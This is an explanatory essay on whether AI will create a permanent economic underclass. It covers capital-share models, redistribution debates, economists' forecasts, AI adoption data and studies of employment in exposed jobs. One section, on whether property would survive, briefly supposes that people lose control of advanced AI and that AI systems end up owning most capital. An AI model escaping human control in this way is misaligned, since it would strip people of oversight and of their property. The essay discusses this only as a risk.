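Sun (2026) interviewed more than 50 researchers, economists and policy specialists for *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?*, an essay published in *The New York Times* in spring 2026. It describes a theory that people have a limited time to build wealth before AI and robots can fully replace human labour, after which everyone stays in their current class. Yash Kadadi, a 23-year-old start-up founder, told Sun that his peers see this year as the "last chance to be a part of the innovation". Sun adds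 that most economists and AI experts do not expect the theory to come true.

Sun later told an interviewer that the permanent underclass was "a meme and a hyperbole", and that she didn't think most people in Silicon Valley sincerely believed in it (Truex, in *Will AI Create A Permanent Underclass?*). But she had heard people in their twenties give it as their reason for taking a job, and she found that most people she knew in the AI industry expected AI to increase inequality.

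People in the industry who worried in private "suddenly became optimists" once Sun began recording. She noticed that Altman and Amodei softened their warnings about jobs as their companies prepared to go public, and concluded that the earlier warnings had been sincere. This is evidence against the idea that the warnings were only marketing, but it isn't conclusive, since talk of replacing workers may appeal to private investors more than to voters.

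Pulsar, a company that analyses online audiences, observed in *Am I part of the Permanent Underclass now?* in mid-2026 that people who use the phrase are increasingly talking about different things. In the theory Sun describes, the underclass is everyone without capital. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that AI might create an unemployed or very low-paid underclass of people with "lower intellectual ability", which would grow as AI improved. Many of the replies Sun received on Instagram said that America already had an underclass.

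### The premises

Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* notes that the fear depends on "a fairly specific set of premises". They are roughly these:

1. AI and robots replace most human labour.
2. The owners of capital then receive nearly all income.
3. A small minority owns most of the capital.
4. People without capital can no longer acquire it.
5. Governments do not redistribute income or wealth.

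It follows that people who own nothing when the change comes will stay at the bottom, and so will their children. Many people who make this argument also advise getting rich before the change comes.

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, by the economist Trammell and the podcaster Patel, gives the fullest version of the economic argument. It starts from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that wealth tends to concentrate over generations unless governments redistribute it or a shock such as a war destroys it. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past but that AI will probably make him right about the future. They aim to work out what would follow from full automation, and they set no date.

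### Will AI replace most labour?

Trammell and Patel use "full automation" to mean that machines could produce every good and service, or a close substitute, and that capital is abundant. People might still work in such an economy, and their wages might even be very high.

City Journal, published by a free-market think tank, rejects the premise. It argues that people's wants are infinite, so workers whom machines replace in one job can always move to another, including jobs nobody can yet imagine. Sun replies in *notes on AI, labor, and China* that more demand for a product means more demand for workers only if people are needed to make it. If AI can write all software, a tenfold rise in demand for software creates no work for programmers. Past machines left many tasks that only people could do, so the history of automation can't show what happens when few such tasks remain.

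Another objection is that people will keep the work at which AI's lead is smallest. Suppose an AI system files documents twice as fast as a clerk, but computing power is scarce and the system rents for $500 an hour because it could be doing research instead. Nobody uses it for filing, and the clerk keeps the job. But if new chips cut the rent to $2, the clerk can't charge more than $1 an hour. Scarce computing power can protect a job, but as computing power becomes cheap, the job may no longer pay enough to live on.

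Some work, such as teaching, nursing or therapy, may also be worth more because a person does it. Sun cites the economist Alex Imas and the columnist Ezra Klein, who expect spending to shift towards such services. But when her own therapist doubled the hourly rate, she stopped going and talked more to Claude. Pay for personal services could also fall if many displaced workers moved into them.

Sun still thinks full automation is far off, partly because people in the AI industry generalise from programming, as Shumer did. Programming is easy to test, takes place on a computer, and has vast amounts of public code on which developers can train AI. Few other jobs have all these features, which makes the premise doubtful for the next few years. Sun writes that she has "no clue" how AI will change work over the very long term.

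### Capital's share of income

Income comes from labour, as wages, and from capital, as profits, interest and rent. Trammell and Patel put capital's share in rich countries at between 20% and 40% through most of their history. Economists often model production with this formula:

Y = (aK^r + (1 − a)L^r)^(1/r)

Y is output, K is capital and L is labour. The number a sets capital's share at the starting point, and r sets how easily firms can replace labour with capital. Economists usually measure this ease by the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r). At an elasticity of 2, if wages rise 10% relative to the cost of machines, firms use about 20% more machines per worker.

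When the elasticity is below 1, capital and labour mostly need each other. Trammell and Patel's example is a third hammer, which adds little for a worker with two hands. When it is above 1, extra machines remain useful even if nobody is free to operate them. If competition makes firms pay capital and labour what each adds to output, capital's share is:

aK^r / (aK^r + (1 − a)L^r)

Suppose a is 0.35 and capital per worker rises tenfold from one unit. At an elasticity of 2, r is 0.5, so 10 to the power r is about 3.16. The top of the fraction is then 0.35 × 3.16 = 1.11 and the bottom is 1.11 + 0.65 = 1.76, so capital's share rises from 35% to 63%. The table shows this case and three others, with changes measured from the starting point.

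| Elasticity of substitution | Capital's share | Output per worker | Capital owners' total income | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 10% | 1.6 times | 0.5 times | 2.2 times |
| 1 | 35% | 2.2 times | 2.2 times | 2.2 times |
| 2 | 63% | 3.1 times | 5.6 times | 1.8 times |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 84% | 4.2 times | 10 times | Unchanged |

At an elasticity of 0.6, capital owners collectively halve their income by accumulating more. Trammell and Patel compare this to oasis owners who dig so many wells that the price of water collapses. At an elasticity of 2, capital owners' income rises more than fivefold.

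But the wage rises too, even when labour's share shrinks. The wage in this model is what one more worker adds to output:

wage = (1 − a) × (Y/L)^(1 − r)

More capital raises output per worker, Y/L, so it raises the wage at any finite elasticity of substitution between capital and labor. At an elasticity of 2, capital's share of income reaches 99% only after capital per worker has grown about 34,000-fold, and by then the wage is 65 times as high as at the start. Workers would be far poorer than the owners of capital, but richer than almost anyone today.

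Most evidence puts the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. This is why they think Piketty was wrong about the past. But the studies measured machines that could do only some of what people do, so they provide little evidence about the elasticity once robots can do nearly everything.

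### Can capital's share reach 100%?

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) accepts that AI could raise capital's share, but objects that the share can rise to 70% and then stop. He sees two ways for it to approach 100%. Either AI replaces people perfectly in everything, or capital keeps growing relative to labour without limit. The second requires that one more machine always earns investors enough to be worth buying, however many already exist.

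The formula shows how demanding this is. As capital accumulates, its return falls. If the elasticity s is above 1, the return approaches a floor equal to the starting return multiplied by a^(1/(s − 1)). Suppose machines initially earn 12% a year before wear. At an elasticity of 2, the floor is 35% of that, or about 4%. If machines lose 5% of their value a year and savers want a 3% return after that loss, investors stop adding capital when the return falls to 8%. By then, capital per worker has grown about fourfold and capital's share has reached 53%. At an elasticity of 5, the floor is about 9%, so investors never have a reason to stop adding capital, and its share heads towards 100%.

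Better AI can also raise the return on machines, which would lift the floor. Albrecht replies that rapid progress makes last year's machines obsolete. He thinks advanced AI hardware could plausibly lose 30% of its value a year, so it would have to earn 33% to cover that loss and the 3% for savers. He says he doesn't know which effect would be larger. The 30% applies only to the most advanced equipment, while buildings and power lines last for decades.

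Albrecht therefore calls a world where labour earns nothing a "knife-edge", and he writes that Séb Krier, another commentator on the essay, reached much the same conclusion. Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, thinks this misses the point, because Trammell and Patel ask what happens once machines have fully replaced labour, when it no longer matters how easily they can replace it. Zvi is right about the endpoint, but if capital's share stops at 53%, most people's main income would still come from work, and a permanent underclass would need another cause.

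### What would cut wages

In the table, firms acquire more machines of the same kind, but AI could instead act as extra workers. Suppose the elasticity between workers and ordinary capital is 1, and companies add nine AI workers, each as productive as a person, for every human one. If the stock of offices, factories and power stations stays the same, output rises 4.5-fold but the wage falls by 55%, because ten workers now share the equipment that one had before. Human workers' wages then make up 6.5% of all income.

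If investors then built ten times as many offices, factories and power stations, the wage would return to its starting level. In this model, wages therefore stay low only while AI workers multiply faster than the things they work with, or if something nobody can make more of, such as land, runs short.

A translator who charges $30 an hour can't keep charging it once an AI does an hour's worth of the same work for $3. If the AI's price keeps falling, so does the most the translator can earn from that work. Other jobs may pay better, but only if AI can't do those cheaply as well.

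Wages can also fall when machines take over tasks faster than new tasks appear for people, as the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have shown. Suppose people do 65% of tasks, measured by value, and receive 65% of income. AI then cuts their share to 50% and raises output by 10%. The average wage falls by 15%, since 0.5 × 1.1 / 0.65 is about 0.85. Output would have to rise by 30% to keep wages level. A technology that replaces people without being much better than them is therefore worse for wages than one that raises output a lot. New tasks that only people can do would raise labour's share again.

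Economists have long known that machines can reduce wages. The British economist David Ricardo first expected everyone to gain from machinery, but by 1821 he had concluded that replacing workers with it was "often very injurious" to them, as Krugman recounts. Wages may recover later, but the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey, quoted by Sun, warns that "the short run can be a lifetime".

The model also has a single wage, so it leaves out pay differences between workers. Inference Magazine's *Will there be extreme inequality from AI?* distinguishes a future in which people skilled at using AI earn far more than others from one in which all income goes to capital. In the first, a person can still, in principle, escape low pay through talent or training.

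### Who owns the capital?

The evidence for concentrated ownership is strong. According to Trammell and Patel, the richest 1% of American households own 54% of the publicly traded shares held by households, the next 9% own 39%, and the poorer half of the population owns 1%. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt. Milanovic, in *How to Control the Increase of Income Inequality Due to New Technologies?*, reports that almost 60% of American households receive no income from capital.

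The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property, usually their own home. Trammell and Patel expect homes to gain little value from automation, because an ordinary house doesn't help to build robots or run data centres. In addition, many of the fastest-growing AI companies are private, so small investors can't buy their shares directly.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that all income went to people in proportion to the company shares they own now. If the economy were ten times as large, the poorer half of Americans would receive on average a fifth of today's average income, and those with no shares would receive nothing. If it were 100 times as large, the poorer half would receive on average twice today's average income. So how poor an underclass would be depends on growth as well as ownership.

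High pay and ownership of capital go together more than they once did. Milanović and Gilman (2026), in *La classe dominante ai tempi dell'intelligenza artificiale*, use the term "homoploutia" for people who are in the top tenth for both earnings from work and income from capital. Milanović (2026), in *The End Of Upward Mobility*, the English version, written with Nils Gilman for the magazine *Noema*, argues that AI threatens the meritocracy. If AI replaced well-paid professionals first, those who already owned shares could live on them, while a poor student who hoped to rise by becoming a lawyer would lose that chance.

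### Does mobility close?

People now move up mainly by earning, saving and investing, or by starting a company. If labour earned almost nothing, the first route would close. Trammell and Patel expect the second to close as well, because AI would do the work of entrepreneurs and its owners would keep the profits. If everyone then saved the same fraction and earned the same return, the relative gaps between families would stay the same. Rich people tend to save a larger fraction and earn higher returns, so the gaps would probably widen. If one family's wealth grows at 20% a year and another's at 15%, the ratio between them grows about eightfold in 50 years.

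Countries could face the same problem. Poor countries have caught up in recent decades by combining cheap labour with imported machines and methods. Trammell and Patel argue that this will stop working when labour no longer matters, and that natural resources couldn't make up for the loss because they provide only about 5% of the world's income. Asterisk calls this prospect a "permanent periphery" for countries that don't build the most advanced AI.

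Fortunes still wouldn't be completely secure. Families could spend their money, invest badly or lose it in a war, and new technologies could make old assets worthless. Trammell and Patel expect wealthy families to protect themselves with trusts that stop their heirs from spending too much. This is a plausible guess, but predictions about future institutions have a poor record. Milanović and Gilman recall that in 1941 the political theorist James Burnham announced that managers were replacing capitalists as the ruling class, but the managers became capitalists themselves.

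### Would governments redistribute?

Trammell and Patel think redistribution should become easier under full automation, as long as democracy lasts. Governments would no longer need to let people keep high earnings to encourage work, and voters see income from inherited capital as less deserved than wages. A small tax could also be enough. If output per person grew tenfold, a 5% tax on income, shared equally, would give everyone half of today's average income.

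The main obstacle to taxing capital is that investors can move it. If an investor had equal amounts of capital in a high-tax and a low-tax country and put all new investment in the low-tax one, returns of 100% a year could leave that country with twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after a single year. At returns of 5%, this would take more than a decade. Trammell and Patel therefore recommend a global progressive tax on capital, but admit that international agreement may become harder to reach.

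Albrecht objects that such a tax would hurt workers during any period when their labour still mattered. If savers insist on earning 3% after tax, a 50% tax means that machines must earn 6% before tax, so firms buy fewer of them and workers become less productive. In the earlier example with an elasticity of 2, the tax would eventually leave wages 23% lower than without it, and workers would be about 10% worse off even if they received all the revenue. But wages would take years to fall that far, and workers could gain from the tax in the meantime. Lower wages would also matter little to people whose labour was already worthless, since the tax revenue would be their main income.

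City Journal warns that generous transfers would create an underclass by discouraging work. This objection depends on its view that jobs will remain. If machines did nearly everything, little would be lost when people stopped working, though City Journal's concern about crime and drug use among people without jobs would still apply. It recommends removing rules that make workers expensive to employ. The New Republic's *Who Should Own the Robots?* instead proposes making displaced workers part-owners of the capital that replaced them, which would address the ownership premise directly.

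Politicians may have strong reasons to act. In polls that the Democratic strategist David Shor presented in February 2026, 79% of voters worried that the government had no plan to protect workers. But people have less power to demand help if the economy doesn't need them. Amodei told Axios that democracy depends on ordinary people having leverage because they create economic value. Trammell and Patel reply that people could keep some power because they could still cause destruction, and suggest that societies could deliberately preserve such a balance. Zvi thinks that human violence would have little effect against advanced AI, and that help for people without capital would then be charity.

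In April 2026 OpenAI published proposals that included higher taxes on capital gains and a public fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI companies. But according to Sun, a political group partly funded by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had spent over $2 million on advertisements against Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who wanted to tax AI to pay for direct payments to Americans. The group may have opposed him because he had also introduced safety rules for AI developers.

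### Would property survive?

The argument also assumes that today's property rights will last and that people will remain in control of AI. Zvi lists both among the unstated assumptions in Trammell and Patel's essay. If AI systems could own assets, they might invest better than people and end up with most of the capital. If people lost control of AI, their shares would be worthless. He quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares relying on human property law in such a world to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card and waving it at the sea.

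The technology analyst Ben Thompson, also quoted by Zvi, thinks it odd to imagine that AI with such fantastic abilities would remain under human control and subject to the property laws of 2025. He thinks it more realistic that people would lose control, and he expects real abundance to change how people think about property. Either outcome would undermine a plan to escape the underclass by buying shares, though only a loss of control would make everyone worse off.

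Krier's more general objection is that long-range predictions combine many assumptions, any of which could change the result. If someone gives each of the five premises a 70% chance, assuming that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all five hold is 17%. With 90% each, it is 59%. Some of the premises support one another, since people without economic power may also find it harder to win redistribution. Multiplying five independent guesses would therefore make the conclusion look too unlikely. Even a 17% chance of a permanent loss would justify modest precautions.

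### The deadline and the advice to get rich

The five premises don't specify when the change will come. Trammell and Patel cite the survey by Grace and colleagues, which they read as giving a 25% chance that machines could do all human work by 2058. Kadadi's "last chance" would need much faster progress, including robots that can do physical work. Even then, capital would take time to accumulate. If capital per worker grew by 20% a year at an elasticity of 2, capital's share would take about 13 years to rise from 35% to 63% and 57 years to reach 99%. Wages would rise throughout, so people could still save. That opportunity would end much sooner if cheap AI workers pushed wages down first.

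The advice to get rich first also assumes that a person's effort substantially improves their chance of owning enough capital, that the assets keep their value after the change, and that governments neither confiscate them nor provide well for people who own none. Kadadi describes peers who fear that a future model will make it impossible to build a software company. If that happens, existing software companies may lose their value too, and their founders would need to sell in time to keep their wealth.

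In an interview transcribed by traeai, Sun points out that most people have no chance of escaping the underclass by getting a job at OpenAI. Qureshi, who introduced the interview for 80,000 Hours, writes that when Sun asked AI researchers what they would tell an ordinary 17-year-old, almost all said they had no idea. But the theory helps AI companies recruit. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Sun that people take AI jobs they find distasteful because they expect few later opportunities to make money.

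Trammell and Patel offer investment advice, but only to readers who care more about their rank in the future distribution of wealth than about how much they will have. Such readers should accumulate capital early, try to get into private AI companies and take unusually large risks, although they will probably go bust. Someone who fears poverty should do nearly the opposite. A gamble with a 5% chance of multiplying savings by 20 and a 95% chance of losing everything leaves average savings unchanged, but 19 gamblers in 20 would enter the automated economy with nothing. Steady saving in a broad mix of shares would suit someone who fears poverty better, and it doesn't require knowing when that economy will arrive.

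Governments face a different choice because they can act on ownership and taxes for everyone at once. In *The AI Labor Debate*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Tawil (2026) argues that they can justify starting now without knowing whether AI will eliminate jobs, reshape them or create new ones. This argument is most persuasive for measures that would help in all three cases, such as better support for people who change jobs. A global tax on capital is harder to justify before anyone knows whether capital's share will keep rising, because Albrecht's objection is strongest while people still live mainly on wages.

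## Forecasts of AI adoption and jobs, compared with the data

Economists have recently forecast how far capital's share of income might rise by specific years. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public between October 2025 and February 2026. Trammell is a coauthor, and Open Philanthropy funded the work. The questions had resolution criteria, so anyone will be able to score the first forecasts in 2030.

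### What economists expect

Participants spent about eight hours each on the survey. They forecast the American economy, first as they expected it to turn out and then under three scenarios for what AI can do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI handles half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it handles nearly all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and can compress years of research into months or days. An ability counts only if the AI is as cheap and reliable as a person, but it counts even if companies have not adopted it.

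On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 13% and the public gave it 18%. The table shows the median forecasts for 2050.

| United States | Recent figure | Economists, 2050 | Economists, 2050, if AI progress is rapid | AI experts, 2050, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual economic growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 5.3% |
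| Adults who work or are looking for work | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55% | 54% |
| Labour's share of income | 55.5% | 50% | 45% | 40% |
| Wealth owned by the richest tenth of households | 71.2% | 75% | 80% | 80% |
| Median household income, after inflation | $80,610 | $93,175 | $100,000 | $95,000 |

Economists expected AI to improve a lot and the economy to change fairly little. They wrote that electricity, cars and personal computers had taken decades to raise productivity, that power stations and data centres take years to build, and that an ageing population and trade wars would offset some of the gains. Their growth forecast for the next few years was still higher than eight of the nine official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared it with. Even for the rapid scenario, no group's median forecast came near the 30% annual growth that some models of explosive growth predict.

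Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts to take their survey, and only about 3% completed it. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, calls the participants "leading economists" in a summary, but only two of the 69 came from the group that the researchers had picked for being well known. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, though adjusting for these differences changed the results little. The survey also displayed historical data prominently, which Karger and colleagues acknowledge may have pulled forecasts towards past trends.

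### How close the forecasts come to an underclass

In the rapid scenario, the economy moves in the direction the underclass argument predicts but stays far short of a permanent underclass. Labour still receives 45% of income, and the typical household earns about a quarter more than in 2023. The richest tenth also owned 80% of American wealth in 1939, and their share later fell, so that level of concentration need not be permanent.

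Still, the poorer nine-tenths of households would gain no wealth from the faster progress if total wealth grew in line with the economy. The forecasts imply that the economy in 2050 would be 25% larger under rapid progress than economists otherwise expect, but these households would own 20% of the wealth instead of 25%. Since 1.25 × 20% is 25%, they would own the same amount as without rapid progress, and the richest tenth would receive the whole gain.

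Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall in participation, or about 10 million jobs, to AI. They reached this figure by comparing the rapid scenario with the slow one, in which participation still falls to 59.2%. The Congressional Budget Office, which makes official projections for Congress, expects about 62% in 2050. If its view of ageing is right, either the economists overestimated the fall from causes other than AI, or some of the fall in their slow scenario is also due to AI.

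The economists also gave some probability to outcomes much worse than their median forecast. When Karger and colleagues combined the economists' individual ranges, they found about a 14% chance that labor force participation would be below 45% in 2050 if AI progress is rapid. The economists put the chance of rapid progress at 14%, so the chance of both is about 2%. Someone who gives rapid progress a 50% chance but accepts the rest of the economists' reasoning would put it at 7%.

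None of these figures measures an underclass directly. Median household income can rise while the poorest tenth lose their earning power, and the main questions didn't cover whether people who fall behind can recover. The survey did cover government redistribution. Economists gave a less than 1% chance that the United States would adopt a universal basic income of $1,000 a month by the end of 2026, although many participants thought rapid progress would make such policies more likely later. Only 37% of economists supported the payment, compared with 48% of the public. More economists (72%) supported retraining, which they expected to raise participation by one percentage point in the rapid scenario.

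### What the experts disagree about

In 2025 the economist Tom Cunningham argued that people who disagree about AI's economic effects mostly disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by splitting the variance (a measure of spread) in economists' forecasts into parts. For economic growth in 2030, more than 80% of the variance came from each forecaster's own uncertainty, 16% from disagreement over what would happen in a given AI progress scenario, and only 0.3% from disagreement over which scenario would occur. For labor force participation in 2050, the two kinds of disagreement accounted for 40% and 0.2%.

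Economists' disagreement about the chance of rapid AI progress explains little of the difference in their growth forecasts. A quarter of economists put that chance at about 7% or less, and a quarter put it at 20% or more. By their median forecasts, rapid progress would add only 0.8 percentage points to growth, so that gap changes expected growth by about 0.1 points. In the moderate scenario, which they considered most likely, a quarter expected growth of 2.2% or less and a quarter expected 3% or more, a gap of 0.8 points.

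For this calculation, Karger and colleagues had to merge the slow and moderate scenarios, so a disagreement over which of those two would happen counts as a disagreement about economics. The rapid scenario also has no upper limit, so it covers both people who expect AI to barely meet its description and people who expect an intelligence explosion. The researchers think such differences account for little of the result, because participants' written reasons showed a similar understanding of the scenarios. So, at least among economists, when someone expects advanced AI is a poor guide to their forecast about jobs.

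### How many firms use AI

The economists who expected modest effects most often gave slow adoption as the reason. The US Census Bureau has measured adoption since 2023. Every two weeks, it surveys about 200,000 businesses on whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. The share that said yes rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the results by the consultant Kent Applied.

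Two changes to the survey question make the longer series easy to misread. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked firms about using AI in "producing goods or services", and about 10% said yes. It then asked about "any of its business functions", and the figure jumped to about 17%, although few firms can have started using AI in those weeks. In October 2026 an order from President Trump led the Bureau to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question, as Willison (2026) describes in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*. The share answering yes fell from 24.6% to 24.2%, and the share answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, according to International Business Times UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. Among firms that answered yes or no, the share using AI rose from 27.2% to 28.1%, so the dip probably doesn't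 mean firms stopped using it.

Sceptics misjudged the same series in 2025. That September the investment firm Apollo published a chart headed "AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies", which showed AI use among firms with at least 250 employees falling from about 14% to 12%. Willison redrew the chart a year later. Under the broader wording, the share for those firms rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October. The change in wording explains most of the jump from 12% to 30%, but not the later rise.

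Other measures give very different adoption rates because they count different things. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 18% of firms, employing 32% of workers, used AI between November 2025 and January 2026. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that over half of American businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026. That figure appears to come from Ramp, a corporate card company whose customers aren't a random sample of firms. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% of small businesses in a Goldman Sachs survey used AI, but Goldman surveyed only graduates of its own business training programme.

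A firm also counts as a user if one employee drafts one email with a chatbot. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of adopters used AI in three or fewer business functions. The share of working hours in which people use generative AI is a better measure of the depth of adoption. Karger and colleagues put it at about 3% in 2024, and the median economist they surveyed expected 10% by 2030, or 24% if AI progress is rapid.

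### Forecasting adoption

The simplest way to forecast adoption is to ask firms about their plans. The Census Bureau also asks firms whether they expect to use AI within six months, and Highfill and Samuels, in *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, compared the answers with what happened. Adoption was at first slower than firms expected, then faster, and most recently close to expectations. On average, the forecasts were within two percentage points of actual use, which was a large error when fewer than one firm in ten used AI. In the latest comparison, according to TechInformed, just over 20% of firms in late 2025 expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% did. A forecast of no change from late 2025 would have missed by about three points.

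Firms' plans don't extend to 2030, so longer forecasts usually rely on an S-curve. Adoption starts slowly because few firms have experience that others can copy. It speeds up as examples spread, and slows again when most of the firms that will ever adopt have done so. The standard formula is:

ln(A / (L − A)) = k(t − m)

A is the share of firms using the technology at time t, L is the ceiling that the share approaches, k is the speed of adoption and m is the date when adoption reaches half the ceiling.

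If every firm eventually adopts AI, L is 100%. The Census figures were 17.3% in mid-November 2025 and 21.5% in mid-July 2026, so the left side of the formula rose from ln(17.3/82.7) = −1.565 to ln(21.5/78.5) = −1.295, an increase of 0.27 in 34 weeks. It reaches zero when half of firms use AI. At the same speed, the remaining 1.295 would take about 163 more weeks, until August 2029. The table shows how the date changes with other ceilings and newer figures.

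| Census figures used | Firms that will ever adopt | Half of all firms use AI |
|---|---|---|
| 17.3% in November 2025, 21.5% in July 2026 | All | August 2029 |
| Same | 80% | December 2029 |
| Same | 60% | December 2030 |
| Same | 50% or fewer | Never |
| 17.3% in November 2025, 24.6% in October 2026 | All | December 2028 |
| Same | 60% | December 2029 |
| 21.5% in July 2026, 24.6% in October 2026 | All | March 2028 |

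The projected date is eight months earlier with newer data, and almost a year and a half earlier with the latest three months alone. Three months is too short to rely on, since a single survey can be off by a point. If the July figure in the first row had been 20.5% instead of 21.5%, the date would have been autumn 2030. Fitting a curve to all 24 surveys that used the same wording gives February 2029.

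The ceiling matters even more, but early data can't show where it is, because a curve with any ceiling above 21.5% can pass exactly through the two figures in the first row. Cloud computing offers some guidance. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, 55% of firms used it in 2025, almost two decades after it became widely available, according to *ИИ играет по-крупному* (2026), a Kommersant article on an OECD report. The OECD expects about 45% of firms to use AI by the end of the decade. With a ceiling of 60%, the Census figures up to July also imply 45% at the end of 2029. AI might reach a larger share of firms than cloud computing has, since software makers can add it to programs that firms already use.

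An S-curve forecasts how many firms use AI at all, so even an accurate one wouldn't show how many jobs are at risk. Bonney and colleagues found that firms which used AI in more functions, or invested more in changing their operations around it, were more likely to report cutting staff. After accounting for these two factors, they found no significant link between staff cuts and how widely employees used AI for their own tasks. The pattern could also arise because firms already cutting costs invested in automation.

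### Employment in jobs exposed to AI

The best-known evidence that AI is reducing employment comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University. They used monthly payroll records from ADP, which processes pay for millions of Americans, and sorted occupations by how much of the work language models could help with. They followed employment by age group from before ChatGPT's release, comparing workers in the same firm. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, such as programming and customer service, fell 13% relative to the least exposed. Older workers in the same occupations saw little effect. In August 2026 the same researchers put the gap for young workers at 19% but found no widespread displacement.

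The 13% is a relative figure, so it can be larger than the actual fall in employment. For example, if young people's employment rose 10% in the least exposed jobs and fell 4% in the most exposed ones, the relative decline would be about 13%.

The comparison within firms rules out causes that affect all of a firm's staff equally, such as a fall in its sales, but not causes that affect junior programmers in particular. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and later cut back, interest rates rose sharply from March 2022, and some companies moved junior work abroad. Unemployment among recent graduates was also already above the average for all workers in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

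Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard used Danish data to test whether AI caused the fall in young people's employment. If it did, the fall should be larger in firms that adopted AI. Karger and colleagues report that they found a similar decline among young Danish workers but no link to whether their employers used generative AI. Humlum and Vestergaard had also surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and matched their answers to official pay records. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they found no average effect on earnings or hours larger than about 1%.

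This is strong evidence against the simple story that a firm buys AI and dismisses its junior staff. But a firm that hasn't adopted AI can still stop hiring because it expects to adopt it, or lose clients who now do the work themselves with a chatbot. The Danish pay data also predate the AI agents of 2026, so they can't show how those agents affect jobs.

In 2025, Martha Gimbel and colleagues at the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, compared how quickly the mix of occupations across the American workforce had changed since ChatGPT with the pace of change in earlier periods. They found that the mix of jobs with high and low exposure to AI was broadly stable. This is compatible with the Stanford result. If a tenth of workers are aged 22 to 25, a fifth of those work in the most exposed occupations, and that group's employment is 19% lower than it would have been, the loss is about 0.4%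 of all jobs, which is hard to see in national figures.

According to Karger and colleagues, a 2026 study by J. Scott Davis of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas found that employment in sectors highly exposed to AI had lagged behind the rest of the economy since late 2022, but wages in those sectors had not fallen. If AI were making these workers less valuable, their wages should eventually fall too. Average pay is slow to reflect this, though, because it rises automatically when a firm stops hiring its lowest-paid beginners.

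Employers report small effects so far. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69% of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives said it had changed neither employment nor productivity at their firm in the past three years. Executives expected AI to cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%. In the United States, a 0.7% cut would be about 1.1 million jobs. Amodei has suggested that unemployment could reach 10% to 20% within five years, which would mean many times as many job losses. Executives may understate the cuts they plan, and they have little track record of predicting AI's effects. Highfill and Samuels often found no clear link between early adopters' reasons for using AI and what later happened in their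 industries.

### The claim that 95% of AI pilots fail

Sceptics also cite weak numbers. In August 2025, news outlets reported that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing, and some investors took this as a sign of a bubble. The figure came from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report by Project NANDA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The group reviewed about 300 publicly announced AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and collected questionnaires from 153 managers at four industry conferences.

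The report states that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. In its breakdown for custom-built or task-specific tools, 60% of organisations had looked into such a tool, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put one into successful use. The 95% therefore includes the 80% that never ran a pilot. Among those that did, the failure rate was 75%. For general chatbots such as ChatGPT, 50% of organisations had run a pilot and 40% had put the tool into use, a failure rate of 20%.

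Even these percentages are rough, because five per cent of 52 organisations is two or three organisations, and managers who attend AI conferences aren't typical. The report counted a tool as successful only if users or executives noticed a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit, so a useful tool with a modest effect could count as a failure. The interviews took place in the first half of 2025, so the figure describes tools that companies have since replaced.

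Project NANDA was developing ways for AI agents to work together, and it concluded in its report that companies needed tools that could learn and remember, which agents promise to do. It therefore stood to gain from finding that existing tools disappointed. Readers who thought AI was a bubble had a different reason to repeat the number. The number deserves little weight because the sample was small and the definition loose. Yotzov and colleagues' finding that nine in ten executives had so far seen no effect on jobs or productivity is a much better one for a sceptic to cite. It comes from a far larger survey and doesn't treat the absence of an effect as a failure.

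### Signs of an underclass

If an underclass formed, fewer people would work, labour would receive less of the country's income and the rich would own more of its wealth. In the Karger survey, economists forecast all three measures for 2030, both in general and if AI progress is rapid, so their forecasts provide a benchmark for each.

| Series | Latest figure in the survey | Economists' forecast for 2030 | Economists' forecast for 2030 if AI progress is rapid |
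|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who work or are looking for work | 62% (February 2026) | 61% | About 59% |
| Labour's share of income | 55.5% (2025) | 54.3% | 52% |
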